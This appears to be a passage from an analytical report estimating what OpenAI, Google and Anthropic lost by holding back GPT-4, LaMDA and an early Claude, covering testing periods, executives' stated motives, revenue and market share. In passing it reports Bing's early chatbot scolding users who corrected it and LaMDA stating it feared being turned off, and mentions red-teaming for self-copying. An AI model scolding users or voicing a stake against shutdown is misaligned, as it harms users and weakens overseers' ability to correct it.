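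| Red-teaming on weapons, cyberattacks and self-copying | Probably not | Little if run alongside tuning, more if it led to retraining |
| Forecasts of how the launch would affect rivals | No | None evident |

The last column is a judgment, since OpenAI published no schedule. Safety work delays a release only when the rest of the company is waiting for it. OpenAI started the red-teaming in August, at the same time as the tuning, so much of it probably caused no delay. The rounds of retraining that followed the testers' findings are the most likely source of delay.

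### Bing and other early users

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, released a new Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot to a limited number of users on 7 February 2023. On the day GPT-4 came out, Microsoft confirmed that the new Bing had been running on a version of it since its launch. By then, many people had been using GPT-4 for five weeks without knowing its name.

Bing's early behavior is also some evidence about whether GPT-4 was ready for release. In long conversations the chatbot produced hostile replies and scolded users who corrected it, and Microsoft soon limited the length of chats. If that was the best GPT-4 available in February, OpenAI had little it could have released safely the previous autumn. But Microsoft had adapted the model for search, which may have caused some of the faults. Microsoft also kept the service open, which suggests it thought a flawed GPT-4 was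 good enough to offer.

Other organizations had access too. OpenAI described talking with launch partners about what they were building, and it was testing how well GPT-4 interpreted images with one partner, Be My Eyes, an app for people with impaired sight. Its own staff used the model for customer support, sales, content moderation and programming. OpenAI therefore benefited somewhat from GPT-4 throughout the hold, and delaying the public release did not shrink its internal lead over rivals.

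When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, ChatGPT's paying subscribers got it with a cap on use, while programmers who wanted to build on it joined a waiting list. OpenAI said it expected to be "severely capacity constrained" and would admit people as it added computing power. Because it was short of processors then, it could not have served many more customers in the autumn of 2022.

The hold can thus be dated from three starting points, each of which assumes something different about what counts as a finished model.

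| Starting point | Length of hold to 14 March 2023 | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| End of main training, August 2022 | About seven months | Customers would have bought a model that had not been tuned |
| Early version in a customer's hands, by about October 2022 | About five months | OpenAI could have supported wide use of a version with weak safeguards |
| Microsoft opens Bing chat, 7 February 2023 | Five weeks | Nothing before Bing was fit for the public |

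The seven-month figure is only an upper limit. A delay of five months is possible if the version Labenz used was good enough to sell, and five weeks is the shortest delay consistent with the record. The evidence supports a range of one to five months at most, and the shortage of processors probably caused some of that delay.

### OpenAI's fear of speeding up the field

OpenAI also worried that releasing GPT-4 would push other developers to race, which would lower safety standards, spread bad habits and bring powerful AI sooner. It called this "acceleration risk" and said it was one reason for the six months of work before the launch.

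OpenAI recruited forecasters based on their records in forecasting competitions and asked them how changes to the launch's timing, its publicity and the way OpenAI would sell the model would affect concrete signs of acceleration. The forecasters predicted that a further six months' delay would reduce acceleration, and so would quieter publicity than GPT-3, the 2020 predecessor, had received. OpenAI published none of their numbers and described the method as experimental. It does not report that the forecasters recommended either step.

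OpenAI released GPT-4 without waiting the further six months and did not explain why. About publicity, it said only that recent launches had shown the limits of keeping quiet, especially when anyone can easily try a new ability. ChatGPT is the obvious example. A separate assessment of GPT-4's effect on international stability concluded that the model would most likely raise demand for competing products in other countries.

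The wish to calm the race between AI developers matters for dating the delay because it is the only motive that could justify waiting after the tests were done. OpenAI does not claim to have held GPT-4 any longer for this reason. It also released ChatGPT in the middle of the same period, hurrying partly because it feared a rival would release a chatbot first. ChatGPT almost certainly did more to start the race than any delay to GPT-4 did to calm it.

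### What the hold cost OpenAI

OpenAI was a small business when it finished training GPT-4. Labenz put its 2022 revenue at $25 million or $30 million, which is $2.1 million to $2.5 million a month. His figure is a recollection, but it gives the right scale for the formula in the previous section. The table shows the lost profit if GPT-4 had doubled those sales, and if it had brought in an extra $10 million a month, which is what half a million subscribers would have paid at the $20 a month OpenAI charged for ChatGPT from February 2023. Both cases assume a 50% margin and no permanent loss of customers.

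| Length of hold | Extra sales of $2.5 million a month | Extra sales of $10 million a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $1.25 million | $5 million |
| 5 months | $6.25 million | $25 million |
| 7 months | $8.75 million | $35 million |

The figures in the right-hand column are too high for the longer holds, because OpenAI had no chatbot subscriptions to sell before 30 November and ChatGPT's popularity surprised the company. The 50% margin is probably too high as well, since GPT-4 was expensive to run. The likely cost is between $1 million and $25 million of delayed profit, most of which OpenAI could recover once the model was on sale.

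A larger loss is possible but seems unlikely. If OpenAI had launched a GPT-4 chatbot in October 2022, the surge in consumer use might have begun some weeks earlier. But ChatGPT drew its users with an older model, and Altman later said that its ease of use mattered more than the underlying model. OpenAI also benefited from the delay, because feedback from ChatGPT users improved GPT-4. Kahn suggested that this data might give the company an advantage that rivals would find hard to match.

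Almost no customers left, because no other developer offered them anything better. The technical report compares GPT-4 with the best results that other developers had published. On a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and the best outside language model, from Google, scored 70.7%. On short programming tasks, the scores were 67.0% and 26.2%. GPT-3.5, which customers could already use, scored 70.0% on the multiple-choice questions and 48.1% on the programming tasks, so it was about level with the best published rival on general knowledge and well ahead on programming.

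OpenAI chose these comparisons, and they leave out models whose makers had published no scores. But Google was not selling its strongest models at the time, and Anthropic was keeping Claude back. Most customers also did not know GPT-4 was ready, so they could not leave because they were tired of waiting for it. OpenAI later disclosed almost nothing about how it had made the model. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, told Kahn that this was mainly because of competition.

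GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index of released models for 352 days after its release. Had OpenAI waited the forecasters' extra six months, until 14 September 2023, and its rivals kept to their own dates, GPT-4 would still have led for 168 days, longer than any single model has since. OpenAI would have lost much more in sales than it did from the actual hold, because by then ChatGPT had created a mass market. The forecasters argued that rivals would have moved more slowly too, in which case the lead would have lasted longer than 168 days.

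### How long developers test models now

People judged later testing periods against GPT-4's, and for a while these periods got shorter. In April 2025 Cristina Criddle reported in the Financial Times that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its newest models, and that some testers of its o3 reasoning model had less than a week. OpenAI said that automated tests had sped up the work. One person who had tested GPT-4 told Criddle that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

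Comparing six months with one week exaggerates the change in effort. A GPT-4 tester who spent 40 hours over half a year put in the same time as someone who worked full-time on o3 for a week. But the o3 tester could not test the model again after the developer retrained it, and had less time to find abilities that nobody thought to look for. Developers also release models much more often now, and many are minor updates to models they have already tested. A short test may be reasonable for these, though it would not have been for GPT-4.

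The interval lengthened again in 2026 for the models that developers considered most dangerous. Anthropic held back its Mythos-class models for about four months, and OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for at least 27 days before release, though it also paused some training that summer. Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model in its own research, and OpenAI's account of GPT-4 describes no similar wait.

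These figures measure different things. The 2025 reports give the number of days testers had with a model, while the Mythos interval runs from a finished model to general release and includes months of building safeguards against cyberattacks. As with GPT-4, estimating the delay for a recent model therefore requires separate dates for the end of pretraining, the first version customers could have used, and the start of outside testing, and developers seldom publish all three.

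## Sorting caution from other motives in Google's case

OpenAI was fairly open about why it waited to release GPT-4, and the main difficulty in estimating what it lost is dating the delay. Google's delay in releasing LaMDA is also hard to date, and its motives are even harder to establish. Google's executives gave different reasons at different times for keeping the chatbot from the public, and analysts and former employees have offered others. The reasons affect the estimate, because losses from waiting until a product works, or until the company can afford to run it, are not due to caution.

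### LaMDA from 2021 to 2023

Google announced LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications) in May 2021. It had trained the model on conversations so that replies would make sense and respond to what the user had just written. In the announcement, Google warned that language models can repeat bias, hateful speech and false information from their training data. It also said it was working to bring conversational abilities into more of its products, so it intended LaMDA to reach customers eventually.

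Most people first heard of LaMDA in June 2022, when Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, claimed that the model was sentient. His evidence was nine conversations, one of which included the chatbot's statements that it was a person and feared being turned off. According to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, Google put him on leave for breaching confidentiality because he had hired a lawyer to defend LaMDA's right to exist and had spoken to a member of the House Judiciary Committee. Google dismissed him in July. That September, Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, called LaMDA "not sentient by any stretch of the imagination", as Robison (2022) reported in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says ‘broken’ Google Voice assistant proves that A.I. isn’t sentient*.

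Despite the dispute, Google gave a few outsiders very limited access to LaMDA. On 25 August 2022 it launched AI Test Kitchen, an app that people in the United States could ask to join. SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022) reported that the company would admit them in small groups. Engadget's *Google is taking reservations to talk to its supposedly-sentient chatbot* described three guided demonstrations, in which users could name a place and explore it in imagination, have a goal broken down into smaller tasks, or talk about dogs.

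LaMDA was still at that stage when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 6 February 2023, Google announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on a lighter version of LaMDA, and on 21 March it began admitting people from a waiting list.

The hold therefore lasted at most 22 months, or just under seven months if counted from Test Kitchen and 16 weeks if counted from ChatGPT. Google was hurrying during those last 16 weeks, so they are hard to count as restraint. The clearest period of voluntary delay is the three months between Test Kitchen and ChatGPT, when Google had a version it was willing to show but chose to offer it only through three demonstrations.

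### The reasons Google gave

About two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Google employees asked at a company-wide meeting whether the company had missed its chance. According to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*, which relayed a CNBC report, Pichai and Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, answered that a company of Google's size had to move "conservatively" because of the "reputational risk". Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* explained that a small startup has little to lose if its chatbot makes hateful or false statements, whereas Google might lose people's trust in its search results. Dean accepted that conversational answers met a need "that people seem to have", as 9to5Google (2022) reported, and said Google wanted to use language models more prominently in its products once it could get them right.

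Executives gave this explanation after ChatGPT had succeeded, when they had good reason to present a late start as prudence. A statement made four weeks before ChatGPT's release is better evidence, because Google did not yet have a rival's success to explain. Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, told the Associated Press in November 2022 that the company did not want to let people produce material "en masse without any controls" and that doing so would not be responsible. *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT* (O'Brien, 2023) includes the interview. However, Ghahramani was speaking about Google's generative AI in general and did not discuss LaMDA's particular faults.

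Pichai gave a more technical account in April 2026 on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by Stripe co-founder John Collison. He said that LaMDA was in effect an early ChatGPT, but that Google had no complete version trained with human feedback (RLHF, the method OpenAI used on GPT-4). He said the version he saw was "a lot more toxic" and that Google could not have released it at the time. He added that years of measuring search quality may have given the company a higher bar for new products. The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) presented this as a decision to delay on safety grounds. Pichai's words only partly support that reading, because a chatbot that lacks much of its post-training is closer to an unfinished model than to a finished one on hold.

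Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said in September 2024 that the company had been "too timid to deploy" language models, as Benzinga's *Google Co-Founder Sergey Brin Admits Company Was 'Too Timid'* reported. In December 2025 he told an audience at Stanford that Google had been "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things", according to the transcript in Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025). He also said that Google had "messed up" by spending too little on computing power after its researchers published the transformer, the 2017 design that nearly all large language models use.

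Brin and Pichai agree that Google's chatbot gave bad answers but disagree about whether that was a good enough reason to wait. ChatGPT's success supports Brin, since millions of people used it even though it also invented facts. Pichai can reply that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with human feedback, which LaMDA lacked, so people's tolerance of ChatGPT doesn't show that they would have tolerated LaMDA.

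### Evidence for the rival explanations

Google's published tests support the complaint about accuracy. For the research paper *LaMDA* (2022), raters checked replies in 784 turns of conversation. They could find a known source for 73.2% of the replies that made claims about the world, and only 65% of the replies that needed a link to a source included one. In a 2022 post about the same work, also titled *LaMDA*, Cheng and Thoppilan wrote that the model remained below human level in safety and factual support, and called Google's measure of safety "very early work". They also noted that Google had designed the tests to be especially difficult, so ordinary users might have seen fewer errors.

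Google invited the novelist Robin Sloan and other writers to test a writing tool that used LaMDA. Sloan soon decided it was of little use to him, although he told O'Brien he believed Google was being thoughtful and cautious. Some of the other writers found the tool handy for research but complained that its sentences were dull and full of clichés.

Serving the answers would also have been expensive. LaMDA wrote several candidate replies to each message, discarded those that scored badly for safety and ranked the rest for quality. For factual questions it then looked things up, and Google's example allowed up to four rounds of this before the user saw an answer. In that example the first draft claimed that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired Joan Miró, who was active decades before her first solo exhibitions, and after two searches the system replaced the claim with one it could support.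 All this takes far more computing than a single reply. When Google launched Bard, it said it had chosen a lighter version of LaMDA because that version needed much less computing power and could serve more people.

Cost probably explains why Google chose a small model and admitted users slowly, but not why it had no public chatbot before Bard. Google had its own data centers and had been designing its own AI chips for years, and it could have limited the number of users, as it later did with Bard.

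Google also had a commercial reason to be wary, since it earns most of its money from advertisements beside search results. ETCentric's *Google Taps Page and Brin to Take on ChatGPT for AI Search* (2023), which summarized a New York Times report, put the search business at $149 billion a year. A chatbot that answers directly gives people fewer reasons to click on an advertisement. But this is an inference from incentives, and neither the reports of the December meeting nor the later interviews contain an admission that Google held LaMDA back to protect advertising. Google had also put earlier language models into search as soon as they improved the results, so it is unlikely that it was trying to shield search from the technology. The executives' fear for the reputation of search, which is also a commercial motive, is much better documented.

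What Google did next gives some support to the explanation that slow internal review delayed LaMDA. In January 2023, the Times reported, citing an internal presentation, that Pichai had tried to speed up product approvals and that Google had created a faster route for them. The company would not have needed one if approvals had already been quick. No published record shows how long LaMDA waited for approval, so review could have delayed it by weeks or by most of a year.

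Another cause, according to both Pichai and Brin, is that Google did not see how much people would want a chatbot. Pichai said OpenAI had been lucky to see, through its work with the programming site GitHub, how sharply each new generation of models improved at writing code. He said Google may have missed that signal. Brin said the company had not taken language models seriously enough.

| Explanation | Does it count as restraint for safety? | Reason |
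|---|---|---|
| Toxic replies | Yes | Google feared harm to users, and other companies released chatbots with similar faults |
| False answers | In part | They can mislead the public, but any company would also want a more reliable product |
| Damage to trust in search | No, though the choice was voluntary | The aim was to protect Google's existing business |
| Cost of serving answers | No | A company indifferent to safety would also have waited or limited access |
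| Threat to search advertising | No | The aim would have been to protect revenue |
| Slow internal review | In part | The checks count, but time spent in a queue does not |
| Failure to foresee demand | No | Google did not choose to give up a market it had not noticed |

Toxicity and false answers are the best documented of these reasons, and Google feared for its reputation largely because of them. Some of the delay was therefore due to caution about harm, but safety does not explain all 22 months, and motives were mixed even in the three months before ChatGPT.

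### The researchers who left

Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, and Daniel De Freitas both worked on LaMDA. De Freitas had also helped build Meena, a chatbot that Google described in 2020 but did not release. They wanted to let the public use their work, but according to later press accounts, Google's executives refused, saying that the chatbot did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. They left in late 2021 and founded Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters. Shazeer later complained that large companies saw too much risk to their brands to launch anything fun.

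Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022, more than two months before ChatGPT. Its small team had built and released a chatbot in under a year, while Google thought its own was not ready. Whether a chatbot is ready depends on its use, since people expect a fictional character to make things up but expect Google to answer correctly. Google could perhaps have reduced the risk to search by launching LaMDA as entertainment under a separate name.

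In August 2024, Google hired Shazeer, De Freitas and some of their colleagues and paid Character.AI to license its technology. Press reports put the payment at about $2.7 billion. Shazeer became one of the technical leaders of Gemini, the family of models that had replaced LaMDA.

The $2.7 billion is the most concrete figure in the case, but only some of it is a cost of holding products back. Google received a license and researchers it badly wanted, at a time when every large developer was bidding for such people. It might have had to pay Shazeer a great deal to stay even if it had released LaMDA. It certainly lost nearly three years of his and De Freitas's work, and nobody can reliably estimate what that was worth. The payment was about 1.5% of the roughly $180 billion a year that Pichai told Collison the company was now spending on data centers and other equipment.

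Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei also left Google, but the hold cannot have driven them away because both were gone years before LaMDA existed. Brin mentioned that Sutskever had left for OpenAI, and Pichai recalled that Sutskever and Amodei had once worked at Google at the same time.

### The hurried launch of Bard

In its first public demonstration, in February 2023, Google's Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Astronomers had taken those pictures years earlier with another instrument. Alphabet's shares fell by nearly 8% on 8 February, a loss of about $100 billion in market value.

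Employees raised the matter at a meeting in early March, according to *Google’s head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* (Mollman, 2023), which drew on CNBC's account. One called the demonstration "demoralizing", and another said that launching AI seemed like "a knee-jerk reaction without a strategy". Jack Krawczyk, who led Bard, replied that it had not launched yet and that Google was still testing it. He also insisted that Bard was not a search engine, but admitted that Google could not stop people from using it as one.

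The $100 billion fall in Alphabet's market value measures how much investors lowered their estimate of the company's future profits in one day. It was not money that Alphabet had or spent. Investors were reacting to Microsoft's presentation of its new Bing the day before as well as to one wrong answer about a telescope in Google's demonstration. By the middle of May, the shares were worth more than before the demonstration.

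The link to the hold is also indirect. Google made the error because it was rushing to respond to OpenAI, which had launched first. Launching in 2022 might have avoided the rush, but a chatbot that made more mistakes than Bard would have given critics plenty of other errors to point to. In any case, an estimate that counts lost chatbot sales should not also count the fall in the share price, because the price already included the sales investors expected.

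### The consumer chatbot market

The formula for lost profit gives a small figure for the hold itself. Bard was free when it opened, and Google did not sell a subscription to its best chatbot until February 2024. A free LaMDA in August 2022 would have brought in almost no extra monthly revenue and would have cost a lot to run. Nearly all of the loss must come from people who got used to ChatGPT and stayed with it.

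Suppose, using invented figures, that an earlier start would have given Google 10 million more subscribers, each paying $20 a month for 24 months. Google would have missed $4.8 billion in sales and, at a 50% margin, $2.4 billion in profit. The missing sales would equal a little over 1% of the roughly $373 billion Alphabet took from search in 2023 and 2024 together. The loss could be much larger if the habit lasts longer, or if people who ask ChatGPT stop searching on Google.

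The reception of other companies' early chatbots suggests that the public would not have liked LaMDA, contrary to the assumption so far. Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to Americans in August 2022, the same month as Test Kitchen, and it drew more attention for its offensive remarks than for its usefulness. In November Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, three days after its launch because it produced convincing nonsense. Gizmodo recalled an older example, Microsoft's Tay, which in 2016 began posting racist messages within a day of its launch. LaMDA would have drawn more users and more scandal than these systems because of Google's name.

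Pichai told Collison that in another version of history, Google probably shipped such a product "nine months later or something like that", but he did not make clear later than what. If he meant later than ChatGPT, Google would have launched at about the end of August 2023, and ChatGPT's success brought Bard forward by roughly five months. That would make Google's restraint more of a settled policy than a brief wait for one more round of tests.

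| Part of the cost | Size | How much to attribute to the hold |
|---|---|---|
| Shazeer, De Freitas and colleagues | About $2.7 billion in 2024, plus their lost work | Some of it; Google's refusals began before LaMDA, and it got a license and staff in return |
| Fall in market value after the Bard demonstration | About $100 billion in a day | Very little; the shares had recovered by mid-May |
| Consumer chatbot subscriptions | $2.4 billion of profit with the invented figures above | Most of it, though the real size is unknown |

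### How long Google's loss lasted

Alphabet's accounts show that revenue from search and related services rose every year, from $149 billion in 2021 to $162 billion in 2022, $175 billion in 2023, $198 billion in 2024 and about $225 billion in 2025. Growth was slowest in 2023, the first full year of ChatGPT, but advertising had weakened across the industry at the time. Search might have grown faster without ChatGPT, so the figures rule out only the collapse that many people predicted when it appeared.

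Investors took longer to be convinced. Collison reminded Pichai that as late as the spring and summer of 2025, the prevailing view was that AI would ruin Google's search business, and the shares traded at about $150. Robison had put Google's value at $1.4 trillion in September 2022, and by December 2025 Stanford's president introduced it as a $4 trillion company.

Google did fall behind in frontier language models, as Pichai acknowledged on Cheeky Pint. He thought outsiders probably saw it catch up when it released Gemini 2.5 in March 2025, about 28 months after ChatGPT came out. Epoch AI's index supports his account of the recovery, with Gemini 3.1 Pro within a point of the leader in early 2026, though OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 have come out since.

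The hold on LaMDA can explain only a small part of those 28 months. Google could have kept its chatbot private and still trained larger models, but Brin complains that it did not buy enough computing power to do so. A hold does deprive a developer of user feedback, which OpenAI got from ChatGPT while it tuned GPT-4. Google had no comparable source until Bard opened.

The loss has lasted longest among consumers. Alphabet said in February 2026 that the Gemini app had more than 750 million monthly users, but ChatGPT has more users than that every week. In mid-2026, Zou's American survey and Sensor Tower's worldwide figures both still showed ChatGPT well ahead of Gemini.

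Google has therefore won back a large part of the market, but not the first place it might have had. This gap is hard to interpret because Google can put Gemini in front of anyone with an Android phone or a Google account. OpenAI cannot do this, so Google's recovery is weak evidence of how a smaller company would fare after the same delay. ChatGPT also had the better model for most of 2023 and 2024, and many of its users would have chosen it even if LaMDA had come out first.

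### What ChatGPT did to Google's caution

Google reacted to ChatGPT within weeks. Managers asked one AI team to prioritize a response, according to an internal memo obtained by CNBC. Pichai brought Brin and co-founder Larry Page into several meetings on AI strategy, although neither had been closely involved in running the company for some time.

The presentation the Times described in January 2023 also set out changes to the rules. A fast-track process called the Green Lane pushed the employees who check whether technology is fair and ethical to approve AI projects more quickly. Google would also find ways for the teams that build AI to conduct their own reviews, and it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take when releasing the technology. Sam Altman of OpenAI said on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase", and promised that his own company would accept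 less and less risk as its models became more powerful. Two years later, OpenAI was giving some outside testers less than a week to test a new model.

Letting a team review its own work can save a lot of time because its members already know the system, but it also leaves the decision with people who want to launch. Google has not published how many days the Green Lane saved or which products went through it, so readers have to judge its effect from the launches that followed.

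Those launches were quicker, and some were careless. Google still opened Bard through a waiting list and called it an experiment, so it kept some of its earlier caution. In February 2024, however, users found that Gemini's image generator produced historically absurd pictures, such as racially diverse soldiers in Nazi uniform. Google stopped it from making images of people and took about six months to restore the feature. In March, Brin told a gathering of programmers that the company had "definitely messed up" and blamed the failure mostly on a lack of thorough testing, according to the transcript in *Sergey Brin on Gemini 1.5 Pro (Goldfish)*. Fortune (2024) reported that he also said other companies' models would produce strange results under close testing.

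At the same event, Brin said that Gemini 1.5 Pro had begun as a step in an experiment on training larger models, and that when staff saw what it could do, they decided not to wait to release it. Only 18 months earlier, Google had offered LaMDA only through three demonstrations.

In a 2024 interview, Pichai still described a trade-off between speed and responsibility and said Google might sometimes slow a launch (Business Insider, 2024). But a rival's success had made the company more willing to release first and make corrections afterwards, and Google had made that change before it could know whether its earlier caution had done it much harm.

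## What would have happened if Anthropic had released Claude in 2022

OpenAI and Google already had customers when they held their models back, so an estimate of their losses can start from their sales. Anthropic had nothing on sale in 2022, so an estimate of its losses depends almost entirely on what would have happened if it had released Claude that year. At least three outcomes are plausible.

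### The Claude of spring 2022

On 8 March 2023, six days before Claude went on sale, Anthropic disclosed in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it had trained the first version in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Co-founder Ben Mann has mentioned March 2022, which is consistent with that. A Reuters report carried in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026) gives the date as "early 2022".

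At first, only Anthropic's staff seem to have used Claude. Before the launch, the company also let a few businesses try it, including Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo, so the last part of the delay was a limited release. Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026) names all three as early partners.

It is hard to judge how good the 2022 model was, because Anthropic does not appear to have published any test of it against GPT-3.5. The best clue is the company's statement in March 2023 that it had begun deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had become smaller. That implies Claude was well ahead of anything the public could use in spring 2022, and perhaps still slightly ahead a year later. Any remaining lead disappeared on 14 March, when Anthropic launched Claude and OpenAI released GPT-4.

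Claude's advantage over what OpenAI had internally was probably much smaller. OpenAI has said that the GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT finished training in early 2022, so the two companies' models were about the same age. Scale AI, a data company, tried Claude and ChatGPT on the same prompts in January 2023 and judged Claude a serious competitor that wrote more naturally but made more mistakes in code. By then Anthropic had been improving Claude for months, so the comparison is weak evidence about the spring 2022 version.

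### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave two reasons at different times. In 2023 it stressed research, arguing that some safety methods work only on large models, so it needed Claude in its own lab whether or not it released the model. It also wrote that it generally did not publish work on making models more capable, to avoid speeding up the field, and that it tried to be careful even about demonstrations.

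In February 2026, Amodei emphasized the risk of a race when he discussed the 2022 decision with the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath. Kamath had told him that people distrust anyone who claims to be doing good, and Amodei offered the decision as proof that Anthropic meant what it said. According to the transcript published by The Singju Post (2026), he said the company had been "worried that it would kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. He said Anthropic waited until another company released a chatbot, then felt free to release its own.

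He said the world "probably gained a few months" and that the choice was "very commercially expensive" because "we probably ceded the lead on consumer AI". NDTV's article quoted him accurately, but the summary at the top said the decision had cost Anthropic its "market lead", leaving out both "probably" and the limit to consumer AI.

There is some evidence that the policy existed before ChatGPT's release made it look wise. An outsider who discussed it with Amodei in late October 2022 later wrote that he had understood the plan was to build frontier models, release only second-best ones and let others move first. Because he wrote this afterwards, it is weaker evidence than a document from the time. A small company with no sales staff also had practical reasons to delay a launch, which neither of Anthropic's accounts mentions.

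### How much of a head start Claude could have had

Anthropic needed time to turn a model into a product. The best guide to how much time is how long it took to release Claude after ChatGPT's release removed its reason for waiting. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022 and Claude on 14 March 2023, 104 days later.

If Anthropic had started that work as soon as it had the model, Claude would have gone on sale between mid-June and mid-September 2022. The earlier date, 24 weeks before ChatGPT, assumes Anthropic had the model on 1 March, and the later date, 11 weeks before ChatGPT, assumes it had the model at the end of May. The hold therefore lasted six to nine months, not a full year, and Anthropic gave up a head start of about two and a half to five and a half months. This estimate may overstate the head start, because in the winter of 2022–23 Anthropic had a more mature model and a rival's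 product to learn from.

### If Claude had won the consumer market

The case for Amodei's claim begins with ChatGPT, which attracted more than 100 million users in about two months with a model that was no longer new. Anthropic had a comparable model in 2022 and could have built a similar chat page. Surveys of consumer habit suggest that many people never left the first assistant they tried, and ChatGPT kept its lead even after Microsoft and Google, both far richer than OpenAI, launched competitors within four months.

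Meta and Character.AI had both opened chatbots to the public by September 2022, and neither caused anything like the excitement that ChatGPT later did. OpenAI was also better known than Anthropic because of GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2. A chatbot from a company few people had heard of might have attracted mostly programmers and journalists.

Anthropic's later behavior also counts against the claim. In March 2023 it offered Claude mainly to businesses that applied for access. It opened Claude to the general public on the web in July 2023, more than seven months after ChatGPT's release, and released a phone app in May 2024, a year after OpenAI's. A company that badly wanted the consumer market would have moved faster. Amodei could reply that the slow start was a result of the hold, because ChatGPT had already taken that market. But he also told Kamath that Anthropic dislikes advertising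 and doesn't make models that generate images or video. Both choices limit its appeal to people who don't want to pay, and neither is related to the 2022 hold.

### If OpenAI had followed within weeks

OpenAI could have responded quickly to an early Claude release. According to the four people who spoke to Reuters, it built ChatGPT in about two weeks, partly because it already had the components. Some employees were working on a "super-assistant", and John Schulman, a co-founder, was separately working on a chat interface. No one has said how far along either project was in the summer of 2022, so a response in July might have taken longer than two weeks, but two or three months seems ample.

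OpenAI also had a better model, GPT-4, which it finished training that August but had not yet released. If Claude had been gaining users, OpenAI could have released a GPT-4 chatbot that autumn. Anthropic had no model to match GPT-4 until it released Claude 3 in March 2024.

ChatGPT kept its early lead when richer rivals arrived, but it had the best model available for most of the following year. An early Claude would also have benefited from its first users' habits, but it would have faced a stronger competitor within months. Anthropic might have kept a large minority of the market, which is more than it got, but probably not first place.

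### If Anthropic could not have served the demand

Anthropic had about 40 employees in April 2022, when it announced a $580 million funding round, according to Financial Express. Contrary Research put its staff at 1,097 in 2025, up 471% since 2022, which implies about 190 people in 2022. Both 2022 figures can be right only if Anthropic grew quickly that year and Contrary Research counted at the end of it.

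OpenAI had several hundred employees and the use of Microsoft's data centers, but it could not keep up with demand for ChatGPT. TechYes' *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024) quotes a recollection that the dashboards monitoring the service "were just always red". Users grew used to seeing a notice that ChatGPT was at capacity.

If Claude had been as successful as ChatGPT, running it could have used up much or all of Anthropic's 2022 funding round within a year. In December 2022 Altman put the cost of an average ChatGPT conversation in single-digit cents. If 100 million people each had ten conversations a month at 2 cents each, the bill would be $240 million a year, about 40% of the round. At 5 cents each it would be $600 million a year, more than the whole round. Anthropic had meant that money for infrastructure to study larger models. The usage figures are hypothetical, but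 they are modest for a popular product.

Anthropic could have raised more money, since a hit product attracts investors. Within two months of ChatGPT's launch, Microsoft was preparing to put a reported $10 billion into OpenAI. But Anthropic could not have gone back to Sam Bankman-Fried, who had led its $580 million round, because his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed on 11 November 2022. Anthropic kept the money he had already invested. Six months after Claude went on sale, Anthropic announced an investment of up to $4 billion from Amazon.

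Turning new money into working processors also takes time. The number of processors Anthropic had in 2022 is not public, so nobody can say how many users it could have served. It could have admitted people from a waiting list, as Google did with Bard, but those still waiting could have tried OpenAI's product when it appeared. The shortage of processors would probably have stopped Claude from gaining an unassailable lead in the few months before it had a competitor.

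### What the lost chance was worth

A lasting Anthropic lead among consumers seems the least likely of the three outcomes. A 10% chance is a reasonable guess, and 25% is generous. The value of such a lead is easier to estimate, because OpenAI's revenue provides a guide. Silicon UK's *Anthropic 'Reaches $3bn' AI Revenue Rate, Spurred By Business* (2025) reported that OpenAI had revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024, expected more than $12 billion in 2025 and earned most of its money from ChatGPT subscriptions. Half of the combined revenue for those two years would be about $7.9 billion.

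OpenAI's valuation gives a much larger figure. Investors valued the company at $300 billion in early 2025, and the right-hand column of the table assumes that half of this was for ChatGPT.

| Chance of a lasting lead | Expected subscription sales lost, 2024–25 | Expected company value lost |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.4 billion | $7.5 billion |
| 10% | $0.8 billion | $15 billion |
| 25% | $2.0 billion | $37.5 billion |

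The two columns measure the same loss in different ways, so adding them would count it twice. The sales figures do not subtract the cost of serving hundreds of millions of people, most of whom pay nothing. The valuation column includes profits that investors hoped to see decades later.

Lost business sales were tiny by comparison. Anthropic's revenue for 2023 was $41 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). That is about $4.3 million for each month Claude was on sale, so six to nine extra months at that rate would have brought in $26 million to $39 million. Even that range is too high, since far fewer companies wanted a chatbot before ChatGPT made them curious.

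The decision also looks more expensive in hindsight than it would have in the spring of 2022, when nobody knew that a chatbot could reach 100 million people in two months. OpenAI didn't know it in November either. Liam Fedus, a ChatGPT researcher, recalled a launch meeting in a small room, after which "it wasn't like the world just lit on fire". Anthropic gave up something worth billions, but at the time it would have looked like a few million dollars of sales and some publicity. Amodei's phrase "very commercially expensive" is a fair description of the result, but it is weaker evidence of how hard the choice was to make.

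### Why OpenAI hurried ChatGPT out

According to the Reuters account, OpenAI officials had considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023, alongside GPT-4. In mid-November 2022 they heard rumors that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Altman told employees to produce one as fast as possible, and ChatGPT came out about two weeks later.

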